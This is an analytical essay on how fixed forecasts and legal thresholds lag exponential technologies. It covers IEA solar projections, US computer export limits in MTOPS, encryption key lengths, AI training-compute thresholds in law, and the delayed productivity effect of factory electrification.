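Critics usually compare annual additions, the generating capacity of all the solar panels installed in a year, measured in gigawatts (GW, or billions of watts). If additions stay at 100 GW a year, total capacity keeps rising, but by a smaller percentage each year. Flat additions mean that exponential growth in total capacity has ended. In fact, total capacity grew 40-fold between 2010 and 2023 (Evans and Viisainen, 2024, *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals*), doubling about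 every 2.4 years.

### How the agency's scenarios produced flat lines

Each edition contains several scenarios, which differ mainly in what governments do. The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey examined the 2017 and 2018 editions in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*. In the central scenario, governments kept their existing policies and renewed them when they expired. In another they let the policies lapse, and in a third they adopted more ambitious ones. In the 2017 edition, renewing the policies rather than letting them lapse almost doubled projected annual installations by 2040, and the more ambitious policies roughly doubled them again. Koomey concluded that the agency treated policy as the main, and perhaps only, driver of growth.

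If only policy drives growth, constant policy produces constant additions. Each year the agency raised its starting point to match the latest figures for solar installations, then projected little or no growth from there.

Koomey thought this inconsistent. Solar additions had grown for a decade under existing policies, so keeping those policies should have allowed more growth. Costs would also have kept falling. At 100 GW a year, the world would install 2,000 GW in twenty years. If it started with about 500 GW, cumulative production would increase fivefold, or 2.3 doublings. Koomey puts the historical fall in cost at 20 to 25% per doubling, which would make panels 40 to 49% cheaper after the twenty years. For additions to stay at 100 GW a year, something would have to stop people from buying more panels at the lower price.

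He suspected that the agency's model limited the share of electricity that solar and wind could supply. He and his colleagues had earlier studied the US government's main energy model and found three layers of arbitrary limits, which held back wind power even when the team added high carbon taxes. But he had no direct evidence of such limits in the IEA's model, and could not explain why they would take effect in a scenario's first year.

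Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer of LUT University in Finland reviewed every World Energy Outlook from 1993 to 2022 in a peer-reviewed study, summarised in their pv magazine article *IEA’s World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025). They found other assumptions that could limit solar power in the projections. The model appeared to include only large, utility-owned batteries, not those in homes and electric cars, and its scenarios made little use of surplus electricity to produce fuels. The agency's projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, but it made its largest errors on fast-growing technologies.

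### The size of the error

The table compares five projections with later installations. The first figure is an average calculated from the 1,405 GW of total capacity the agency expected by 2050. It does not account for the capacity already in place in 2015 or the panels that would wear out before 2050.

| Projection | Projected additions (GW a year) | Year compared | Actual additions (GW) | Shortfall (GW) | Actual divided by projected |
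|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 Outlook | about 40 | 2020 | 135 | 95 | 3.4 |
| Early 2016 | 50 | 2020 | 135 | 85 | 2.7 |
| 2017 Outlook | about 100 | 2022 | 220 | 120 | 2.2 |
| 2018 Outlook | about 100 | 2025 | just over 600 | 500 | 6 |
| 2021 short-term forecast | 162 | 2022 | 220 | 58 | 1.4 |

The early 2016 figure comes from Business Insider's *One chart shows how solar energy growth is skyrocketing compared to predictions* (2024), which adds that the agency expected a decline to begin the next year. pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) reported that, in the 2018 edition, the agency expected additions to fall to 90 GW a year by 2035. Additions instead grew sixfold from the projected level in seven years, or about 29% a year.

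The errors are larger when the comparison covers more years, so the rows do not show which editions were better. The agency also underestimated total capacity. By 2023 the world had 1,610 GW of solar power, more than the agency expected for 2050 in its 2015 edition.

Even its most ambitious scenario soon looked cautious. The 2022 edition's scenario for reaching net-zero emissions by 2050 had annual solar additions peaking at 657 GW in 2040, according to Lopez and colleagues. The world installed more than 600 GW in 2025, without adopting most of the policies such a scenario requires.

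### Dating the agency's recognition

Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, made the IEA's flat solar forecasts famous by plotting them on one chart with actual installations. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Does the IEA Always Underestimate Solar Energy's Rapid Growth* (2017) reports that he used 13 editions of the forecasts, published over 16 years. By his account, the IEA had assumed in every edition since 2002 that the solar industry would barely grow or would shrink.

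The best date for the change is about 2020. In July of that year, pv magazine USA wrote in *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020) that the agency had finally begun to take solar power seriously. In spring 2021, the agency raised its short-term forecasts for renewable energy by about 25% and projected rising solar additions for both 2021 and 2022. The 2018 edition still showed a decline, so this date is probably off by no more than about two years.

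Measured from 2002, the recognition lag was therefore about 18 years, the same as for American statisticians and computer prices. At one doubling every 2.4 years, solar capacity would have doubled more than seven times during that lag. If we allow the agency five years of data before expecting it to recognise a trend, the lag is 13 years, or a little over five doublings.

The agency kept raising its projections after it recognized solar's growth. In its 2024 edition, it expected more than 16,000 GW of solar capacity in 2050, about 30% more than a year earlier and roughly eleven times its 2015 figure. Its projections for batteries rose even faster. In 2022 it expected 1,296 GW of battery capacity by 2050, but two years later it expected 1,630 GW by 2030.

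The 2024 projection for solar was closer to the earlier flat lines than it appears. Capacity would grow from 1,610 GW in 2023 to 16,000 GW in 2050, an average net increase of about 533 GW a year, which is close to what the world was already installing in 2024. Replacing old panels would raise annual installations, but the scenario still had no long period of exponential growth.

### Whether a scenario is a forecast

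The agency replies that its critics misread the Outlook. In the 2024 edition it wrote that "none of the scenarios should be viewed as a forecast", and that it wanted to inform decision-makers, not predict what they would do. It says its current central scenario shows where existing policies are taking the energy system.

This is a reasonable defence of part of the error, because governments do change policies and installations respond. When the United States extended its tax credits for two years at the end of 2020, the consultancy Wood Mackenzie raised its forecast for American installations in 2021–2024 by 17%, according to PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* (2021). A scenario based on the old law should not have included the extra installations.

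But the defence does not apply to the agency's own short-term forecasts. The IEA's *Renewables 2025* (2025) explicitly presents "forecasts to 2030", and earlier forecasts in this series were too low. Only a year ahead, the agency expected 162 GW of additions in 2022, which was 26% below the 220 GW it later reported, according to PV Tech's *Solar PV leads global new renewables additions in 2023* (2023).

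In *Hits and Misses*, Pielke (2025) accepts that scenarios are not predictions but argues that they must be plausible to be useful. A scenario that shows a flat line after a decade of rapid growth can be implausible even if nobody intended it as a prediction.

People also use the scenarios as if they were forecasts. In 2024, some American politicians criticised the agency for suggesting that coal, oil and gas demand would each peak before 2030. Its executive director, Fatih Birol, answered that new data had "confirmed and reconfirmed" its position on oil demand, treating that position as a prediction that events could test. Electricity planners and investors need an estimate of future solar power to decide how many power lines, factories and gas plants to build. In *Predicting Solar*, the pseudonymous blogger Cremieux describes the IEA's estimates as the most widely used for this purpose.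 The low projections therefore plausibly misled governments and investors, though Cremieux concedes that it is hard to say how much wasted solar power resulted from them.

### Why the projections stayed low

Companies that sell forecasts made similar mistakes. In 2019, Wood Mackenzie expected annual installations to level off at 120 to 125 GW through 2024. The world passed that level in 2020, and in 2024 it installed more than four times as much. BloombergNEF's 2019 forecast for 2021 ranged from 124 to 157 GW, below the roughly 163 GW implied by the IEA's later count. BloombergNEF admitted that its forecasts had almost always been close to the outcome or well below it. Some forecasts were too high, such as IHS Markit's 181 GW for 2021, compared with the same IEA count.

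One possible explanation is exponential growth bias, people's tendency to underestimate exponential growth when they extend it by eye. In an experiment published in 1975, the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed students a pollution index for five successive years, with values of about 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148. They then asked the students to predict, by intuition, the index five years after the last value. The index multiplied by about 2.7 each year, so the correct answer was about 22,000.

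A later paper, *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, describes the size of the bias with a simple model. When a quantity grows as e^(bx), where x is the number of years, people extrapolate it roughly as if it grew as e^(βbx), with β typically below 0.2. In the pollution example, b is 1, so someone with a β of 0.2 would multiply the last value by 1.22 each year and predict about 400 instead of 22,000. Showing people more of the series did not improve their predictions.

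How researchers present the numbers makes a difference. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar found a much smaller bias when the same process appeared as a decreasing series, although only about a quarter of participants answered the numerical questions correctly. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) tested 521 people and found that they extended straight lines precisely and with little bias. People can therefore read a trend from a chart but have trouble when it curves upward.

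This bias may have made flat projections look more reasonable to the agency's analysts and readers, but it does not fully explain them. Solar additions grew by about 29% a year after the 2018 edition. A person with a β of 0.2 would have predicted growth of about 5% a year, reaching about 140 GW in 2025, which is far too low but still an increase. The agency projected a slight decline, even though it used a computer model and trained analysts, and critics had been pointing out its errors for years.

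The IEA's modelling conventions explain its flat forecasts better than a misjudgment of exponential growth does, because a rule that ties growth to new policies produces a level line either way. This explanation fits the commercial forecasters less well, because they did not have to assume constant policy. They may have doubted that governments would keep paying subsidies or that electricity networks could absorb so much solar power.

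A third explanation is that forecasters expected more harm from being too high than from being too low. Suppose an overestimate does a forecaster four times as much harm per gigawatt as an underestimate. The forecast that minimizes expected harm then has an 80% chance of being exceeded. Such a forecaster should still be too high occasionally. If the 13 editions on Hoekstra's chart had been independent, there would have been only about a 5% chance that all 13 were too low. They were not independent, since one boom could prove several editions wrong. But a cautious forecaster would also have raised the slope as evidence accumulated, so caution can explain why the forecast lines were low more easily than why they were flat.

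Overestimates harm society too. Chinese manufacturers built far more capacity than the market needed. Cremieux reports that about 90% of the country's panel makers were losing money by late 2026 and that more than 70 had filed for bankruptcy since 2024. Forecasts that extended the solar trend more boldly might have encouraged even more factories.

### Installations in 2025 and 2026

The IEA estimated in April 2026 that the world had added just over 600 GW of solar power in 2025, about 12% more than in 2024. China accounted for nearly 370 GW, according to PV Tech's *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA* (2026). A separate research programme under the agency counted about 690 GW, up 15%, with 415 GW in China, according to Solarserver's *IEA-PVPS-Bericht* (2026). The difference between the two world totals is almost as large as the future annual additions that the agency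 projected in 2018.

Official counts miss some panels. Africa imported about 60 GW of solar equipment from China between 2020 and 2025 but recorded less than half that amount in new installations, according to Mail & Guardian's *Global energy crisis sharpens Africa's push for electricity access* (2026). Satellite images showed over 50% more large solar plants than official records did. Even after the agency allowed for these, a gap of almost 30 GW remained between imports and installations, which might consist of panels in storage, re-exports or uncounted small installations. The agency's past projections may therefore have been even further below actual installations than the table suggests.

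In October 2025, the agency cut its forecast for renewable energy additions between 2025 and 2030 by 248 GW, or 5%. Solar power made up more than 70% of the cut. pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025) attributes the reduction mainly to policy changes in China and the United States, which outweighed higher forecasts for India, the Middle East and other markets. The agency expected annual additions to dip slightly from 2026 to 2028 and approach 700 GW in 2030.

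The dip in 2026 appears to be larger. By Cremieux's count, China connected 111 GW in the first nine months, 54% less than in the same months of 2025. Developers had rushed to finish projects before mid-2025, when China replaced fixed electricity prices for new solar projects with competitive auctions. Cremieux estimates that worldwide additions will fall from 634 GW in 2025 to about 515 GW in 2026, the first substantial drop since the industry took off. The IEA forecasts 547 GW for 2026.

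China accounts for all of that fall. Its installations dropped by about 130 GW in nine months, more than the 119 GW drop Cremieux expects in the world total over the full year. Elsewhere, the war with Iran and the disruption of oil and gas shipments through the Strait of Hormuz have increased interest in solar power. AP (2026) reports that the Philippines imported about three times as many Chinese solar products in the first quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. But China's total panel exports were down 8% in 2026, and other countries' installations have tended to follow changes in those exports about a year later.

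### Whether growth is levelling off

A rush before a deadline makes one year look too strong and the next too weak, so the average of the two is a better guide. If additions were 634 GW in 2025 and turn out to be 515 GW in 2026, the average is about 575 GW. The IEA's growth rate of 12% for 2025 implies about 566 GW in 2024 on the same count, which would mean almost no growth since then. That is a clear break from the earlier trend, but two years are too few to show whether it will last.

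Solar power's share of electricity shows no limit yet. Cremieux fitted an S-curve to data from many countries and estimated a ceiling of 6% of electricity from data up to 2015, 9% from data up to 2020 and 22% from the latest data. Each time, the leading country was already above the estimated ceiling. Hungary gets 27% of its electricity from solar power and Chile 25%, and both shares are still rising by two to three percentage points a year. But the agency reports more hours in which electricity prices turn negative or network operators switch off solar plants, so growth may depend increasingly on batteries and power lines.

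In its November 2026 forecast, the IEA expected 3,600 GW of new solar capacity between 2026 and 2031, an average of 600 GW a year (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*). If 2026 additions total 547 GW, the next five years would average about 611 GW, only slightly more than the world installed in 2025. The agency's 2026 Outlook also shows additions of about 600 GW a year until 2040, so its forecast of annual additions is again nearly flat.

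This time, a flat line may be the better short-term forecast. A simple trend rule that Cremieux tested predicted 772 GW for 2026, about 50% more than his current estimate. If the agency had responded to past criticism by extending the trend, it would have made a large error in the opposite direction. Its October 2025 forecast of a slight dip may also be too high for 2026, even though it followed a downward revision.

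The longer-term outlook is much less certain. Lopez and colleagues expected annual additions to reach 1,000 GW between 2025 and 2030. Reaching that level in 2030 from 515 GW in 2026 would require growth of about 18% a year, well below the pace between 2018 and 2025. Cremieux's model gives a 50% chance that additions in 2030 will be between 650 and 1,340 GW, and a 20% chance that they will be no higher than 600 GW. In tests on past years, his method had about half the error of the agency's projections but was still off by 21% on average.

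## Setting rules in numbers that technology overtakes

The International Energy Agency could correct a low solar projection in its next report, but a number in a law stays the same until someone with the authority amends it. If the technology grows exponentially, anyone can estimate when it will reach that number.

### How long a fixed limit lasts

A static threshold is a legal limit fixed as a number that does not move as the technology improves. Suppose a rule applies to computers above a level L and should leave ordinary computers alone. Ordinary computers now perform at a level x(0) and improve exponentially, reaching x(0) · e^(gt) after t years. Setting this equal to L gives the lifetime of the threshold:

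t = ln(L / x(0)) / g

The growth rate g is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so it is 0.69 for computers that double in performance every year. The lifetime also equals the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings between the present level and the limit.

If a technology doubles every 15 months, it reaches a limit set at ten times its present level in about 50 months. Doubling the limit always adds 15 months, but raising it by a fixed amount adds less time with each increase. An extra 7,000 adds 15 months when the limit is 7,000 but only about two months when it is 70,000.

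The result depends on which computers x(0) describes. A rule about supercomputers fails when office computers pass its limit, not when the world's fastest machine does, because the rule is meant to cover that machine.

### American export controls on powerful computers

The United States requires companies to get a licence before they export powerful computers to certain countries, because the same machine can forecast the weather or help design a nuclear weapon. Until 2006 the government measured performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) reports that the Commerce Department required a licence for any computer above 195 MTOPS in 1992 and raised that limit to 1,500 in 1994.

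In January 1996 the department sorted countries into four tiers. Exporters needed no licence for tier 1, which included Western Europe and Japan. For tier 2, which included Latin America and South Africa, they needed one for computers above 10,000 MTOPS. Tier 3 contained 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel, and had a limit of 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones. The government refused almost all exports to tier 4, which included Iran and North Korea.

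The civilian limit for tier 3 then rose from 7,000 to 190,000 MTOPS in six years, doubling every 15 months on average. From August 2000 the same limit applied to military buyers. The third column shows how long each increase would last if ordinary computers improved at that average pace.

| Announced | Tier 3 limit (MTOPS) | Months the increase would last | Months until the next change |
|---|---|---|---|
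| January 1996 | 7,000 | – | 42 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 12 | 7 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 11 | 7 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 7 | 4 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 24 | 12 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 17 | 49 |

The limit rose unevenly around that average. It stayed the same for three and a half years, long enough for computers improving at the average pace to become seven times as powerful, and was then raised five times in 30 months. It also rose faster than processor speed, which doubled about every 20 months in those years. This was partly because officials began to treat machines with more processors as ordinary.

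In *Export Controls* (1998), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, traced the figure of 7,000 to a Stanford University study. The study concluded in 1995 that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already too common to control, and that computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS would be by 1997. By that estimate the new limit would be outdated in a year or two, but it stayed in force for more than three.

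The August 2000 limit left even less room for improvements in computer performance. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), officials set it at 28,000 MTOPS because they expected an eight-processor machine rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available in early 2001. If performance doubles every 15 months, a limit 8% above the best widely available machine lasts less than two months. President Clinton replaced the limit in January 2001, about when the eight-processor machine was due.

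A year later, officials made the opposite mistake. They justified a threshold of 190,000 MTOPS by predicting that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would be widely available in early 2002, and named ten companies that would make them. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that by May only one, Unisys, was making them. Some of the others had no plans to. Officials had relied on what the industry told them and had not formally studied foreign supply.

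Congress added its own delay in a defence law passed in 1997. Exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before sending tier 3 countries any computer above 2,000 MTOPS, and four departments had ten days to object. The President could raise this notification level, but the change took effect only six months after he justified it to Congress. If computing power doubles every 15 months, it grows by 32% in six months. A notification level of 12,500 MTOPS took effect in mid-August 2000, and about two weeks later the President raised the licence limit to 28,000. Congress cut the waiting period to 60 days that October, which reduced the growth during the wait to about 10%.

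Officials knew that computers were improving quickly. Presidents raised the limit seven times between 1993 and January 2002, almost a thousandfold in total. *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (Bureau of Export Administration, 2000) gave "continuing technological advancement in the computer industry" as the reason for the limit of 28,000, and the Bureau of Export Administration (2002) gave much the same reason for 190,000. Officials had trouble deciding what the limit was supposed to achieve as computers improved.

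### The dispute between auditors and industry

The 1997 law required each presidential report to cover three subjects: whether other countries could supply comparable computers, what military uses the computers newly freed from export controls might have, and how those uses would affect American security. GAO repeatedly found the reports inadequate. The August 2000 report discussed 22 military uses, although a government-funded study had listed 172 that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. The report also did not identify which countries could put such computers to military use, because nobody in the government had worked that out.

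GAO also doubted that foreign competitors were ready to supply the computers that American firms could not export. In 1998 it found that subsidiaries of American manufacturers dominated the market overseas and had to obey American rules. Japan, Germany and Britain had similar controls. The American government issued 42 licences in 1997, down from 395 in 1995, and some computers had gone to China and Russia without a licence. Seventeen of them reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and a subsidiary of IBM pleaded guilty and paid a fine of $8.5 million.

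Computer manufacturers thought the limits were futile and that delays would hand sales to foreign firms. By 2004 an ordinary new desktop computer performed at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so the 1996 limit would have required a licence to send many office machines to China. But the burden on manufacturers was modest by then. Licence applications in 2004 covered about $35 million of exports of computer equipment, technology and software to China, compared with $780 million of actual exports of computers and components.

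Linked computers gave the industry a stronger argument. A buyer who cannot obtain one powerful machine can connect many weaker ones, each below the limit. By May 1999 engineers had linked readily available parts into systems that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit the President set more than a year later. One such system was at a research centre in India, a tier 3 country. Scientists at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, warned that ignoring this possibility "leads to a false sense of security".

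Officials disagreed about how good these systems were. Those at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told GAO that linked machines were harder to operate than to build, since staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move data by hand unless a vendor supplied the software. The Defense Department concluded in an October 2001 analysis that linked machines did not match a single powerful computer. The State Department, however, said that linking made effective control impossible. In 2000 GAO called the controls ineffective because of linked machines, but in 2002 it objected that a higher limit would let countries buy computers they had trouble building themselves.

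The two sides were partly arguing about different goals. If the aim is to stop other countries from gaining a certain military capability, the limit should stay at the performance that capability requires. Engineers designed the F-22, the most advanced American fighter aircraft of the time, on a Cray supercomputer of 958 MTOPS. The Department of Energy judged in 1998 that India and Pakistan could use computers of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS to improve their nuclear weapons. Computers at these levels remained just as useful for such work when faster ones existed elsewhere. But if the aim is to preserve an American lead, the limit has to rise with the best American machines.

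The reports to Congress left out what the country was giving up with each increase in the limit, as the auditors pointed out. The manufacturers were also right that no licensing office could keep desktop computers out of 50 countries. By the late 1990s, the government probably could not have kept a limit based on military usefulness, and after that only a limit based on the American lead could work.

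### The change of unit

In November 1995, the Stanford study called MTOPS a poor basis for export controls, but the government did not stop using it for computers until April 2006. The response took more than ten years, or about eight doublings at the rate the limit was rising.

Part of the reason is that Congress had written the measure into law. In January 2001 Clinton said he supported ending the controls because no meaningful standard existed, but he kept them because the statute required it. GAO, the Defense Science Board and a Washington research institute all recommended dropping MTOPS within a few months in 2000 and 2001. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the 1997 requirements.

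According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), MTOPS had come to exaggerate the power of ordinary chips. The measure counted short, low-precision operations, and makers of cheap processors had added circuits for these to handle sound and video. As a result, it overstated the computers' usefulness for science by up to a factor of two. It also failed to distinguish linked desktop chips from vector computers, specialised machines that apply one instruction to many numbers at once and mattered more to weapons designers.

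The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 countries that coordinate export controls, agreed on a replacement in December 2005. The new unit, the weighted teraflop, counts only high-precision operations, in trillions per second. The formula multiplies the peak rate of vector processors by 0.9 and that of other processors by 0.3. The new limit of 0.75 weighted teraflops equals a peak of about 0.83 trillion operations per second for a vector computer and 2.5 trillion for an ordinary one.

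GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that officials had not documented why they chose a threshold of 0.75 over the alternatives. Of 29 computers that had needed an export licence with special conditions since 2002, 28 no longer needed one. The Commerce and Defense departments replied that they had compared a public list of the world's 500 fastest computers with their own tests, and that computing changed too fast for them to list every possible military use. Defense added that computers become obsolete in three to six years. GAO answered that a computer the American government no longer wants may still be useful to another country's military.

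The weighted teraflop corrected the measurement, but the limit was still a fixed number. *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (Federal Register, 2012) records one increase in the limit, and *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (BIS, 2016) records another. Each increase followed a new report to Congress.

When officials rewrote the regulations in 2006, they also found limits they had forgotten. The regulations required 30 days' notice to Congress before a computer was sold to a military or police force in a country that supported terrorism, but since the mid-1990s they had exempted computers of up to 500 MTOPS. Officials raised the general limit several times but overlooked this one. By 2006 no computer that needed a licence was that slow, so the exemption covered nothing. Another provision controlled exports to such countries of any computer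 above 6 MTOPS, roughly the power of an Intel 386 chip from the 1980s. Computers had become so much faster that this limit covered practically all of them, and the government kept it, converted into the new unit.

### Encryption keys with a planned lifetime

People who design encryption face the same growth in computing power, but some of them allow for it when they choose key lengths. An encryption key is a secret string of bits. If an attacker's best method is to try every key, a key of n bits can take up to 2^n attempts, so each extra bit doubles the work. As in the threshold formula, adding b bits extends the key's lifetime by b times the doubling time of computing power.

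The American government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977 with a fixed 56-bit key. That year the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated that a machine costing $20 million could find a key in about a day. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, publicly found a key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. The government approved a successor with keys of at least 128 bits in 2001, 24 years after Diffie and Hellman's estimate.

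In January 1996 a group that again included Diffie published a recommendation that allowed for growth in computing power. *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996) advised keys of at least 75 bits for commercial data that needed protection at the time and at least 90 bits for data that had to stay secret for the next 20 years (IEEE, *Minimal key lengths for symmetric ciphers for commercial security*, 1996). The extra 15 bits multiply the attacker's work by about 33,000, enough to offset a doubling of computing power every 16 months. DES, with its 56-bit key, was 19 bits below the minimum for 1996. At the same pace, 56 bits would have met the standard only until about 1971, six years before the government adopted DES.

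The advice of 90 bits is also a fixed number, but it came with a date after which nobody should rely on it. It could also include a wide safety margin, because fifteen more bits make the key only a fifth longer, and even 128 bits, which at the same pace would last until the 2060s, need very little work from a modern computer. The officials who set export limits could not add such a margin, because a limit high enough to last 20 years would have allowed the export of every computer they wanted to control.

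### Compute thresholds in AI law

Laws on AI now set thresholds in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, much as the export rules set them in MTOPS. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. A 2023 American executive order, since rescinded, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, use the same threshold.

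If training compute grows fivefold a year, it goes from 10^25 to 10^26 in about 17 months (ln 10 / ln 5 = 1.43 years). At fourfold growth, the lower end of the range O'Neill and colleagues report, this takes 20 months. A legislature that sets the higher threshold therefore gains less than two years. By outside estimates, OpenAI had already passed 10^25 with GPT-4, released in March 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law.

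Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning estimated in 2025 that, by the end of 2028, such a limit would cover 103 to 306 models if set at 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 if set at 10^26, with 90% confidence in each range. A threshold that moved with the technology, covering only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, would add about 14 to 16 models a year. A regulator that plans to examine each model closely could probably manage the moving threshold more easily than the fixed ones.

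AI governance researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 for using training compute as a first filter. Developers can estimate it before they start training, and outsiders can check it against the chips and time involved. Compute rises with a model's cost and, on the whole, with its abilities, so a compute threshold spares small firms and universities. Regulators would use the threshold only to choose which models to examine more closely, then decide what to do next based on tests of the model itself. Catching a few harmless models wastes some work, but this is a much smaller problem than in export control, where each licence could delay a sale.

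Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued the same year that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for fixed thresholds to work. Small recent models often outperform much larger old ones. Developers can also improve a model after training by letting it work longer on each question or giving it tools, and a training threshold does not count that computation. This resembles the earlier problem with limits on single computers, which buyers got around by linking several together. In 2024, California's governor vetoed an earlier bill with a threshold of 10^26, warning of "a false sense of security", a phrase the Livermore scientists had used about MTOPS. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same threshold.

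The operation count has a weakness that MTOPS shared. The definitions in the AI Act and SB 53 don't give low-precision operations less weight, although AI developers increasingly train with them because chips perform them faster. Two equally capable models could therefore fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

Better training methods, by contrast, are a reason to lower the threshold. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in predicting text had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. The threshold should fall if the aim is to catch every model above a certain level of ability, but rise if the aim is to watch the most advanced models. The table shows how a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would change under each aim.

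| Years after the start | Threshold that follows the largest models | Threshold that follows a fixed ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| 1 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 4.4 × 10^23 |

After three years the two thresholds differ by a factor of about 2,800, so no single number can serve both aims for long. A fixed threshold lies between the two and gradually becomes wrong for both. The same conflict, between military usefulness and the American lead, existed in the export controls, and officials raised the limit for years without resolving it.

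### Ways of updating a threshold

The AI Act lets the Commission change the threshold without a new law. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it rises by half in three months and more than doubles in six. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model poses none. These exceptions matter more than the exact threshold, because they let officials act on what they learn about a particular model.

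California's procedure is weaker. From January 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them. SB 53 also sets a second fixed threshold by applying its heaviest duties only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. A company whose revenue triples every year grows from $50 million to $500 million in about two years.

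American controls on AI chips show how briefly such numbers can last. The government set performance limits on chip exports to China in October 2022. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced them a year later, after the chip maker Nvidia had designed chips for China that fell just under one of the limits.

Lawmakers could instead write the growth into the threshold, as the cryptographers did with key lengths, but they would then depend on a forecast. If a law raised its limit fivefold each year and training compute grew only threefold, the limit would be 4.6 times too high after three years. If officials in 1998 had based a rule for internet traffic on the popular claim that it doubled every 100 days, the threshold would soon have been too high for the rule to apply to anything.

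Regulators do not have to forecast progress if they tie a threshold to other models. A US export rule of January 2025, which the government withdrew that May, controlled certain closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations but exempted any less powerful than the best model anyone could already download. The limit would have risen automatically whenever someone released a stronger open model. But regulators can apply this kind of rule only if they know how much compute went into other companies' models, which developers often keep secret. Such a rule also frees a model from control when a stronger open model appears, even if the older one is as dangerous as before.

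## Allowing for the delay between capability and economic effect

A model can cross a legal threshold years before it changes how most people work. New technology has to spread through firms and households, a process called diffusion, and firms then have to learn to use it well. Until they do, it may have little effect on productivity, the output an economy gets from each hour of work or unit of input. Officials may act late if they wait for a technology's effects to appear in economic statistics, or prepare for changes that are decades away if they look only at its capabilities.

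### Electric power in factories

*The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) made factory electrification the standard example of this delay. Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and electricity probably first drove factory machinery the next year. In 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical drive in American factories, and only 3% of homes had electric light.

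Most figures in the table come from Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), and the electric share for 1919 comes from David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999). The last two columns are indexes, with 1879 as 100.

| Year | Factory drive, million horsepower | Electric share | Output per hour of work | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 9.9 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
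| 1909 | 18.6 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 29.4 | just over 50% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 43.2 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Output per hour grew by little more than 1% a year for two decades and then by 5.6% a year in the 1920s. Electric capacity rose more than ninefold between 1899 and 1909, about threefold in the next decade and little more than twofold in the 1920s. Productivity grew fastest in the decade when electric capacity grew most slowly in percentage terms.

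Devine explains the delay by tracing how power reached each machine. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop a whole room.

At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept everything else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms through the usual belts and pulleys. In the 1890s some factories began to give each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, so that one department could stop while others worked. This typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%. But fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of a product, so the saving was less than 1% of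 total cost.

The large gains came from unit drive, which put a motor on every machine. Without the shafts, owners could arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes overhead and build lighter, single-storey buildings. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports that electric drive often raised output by 20 to 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers.

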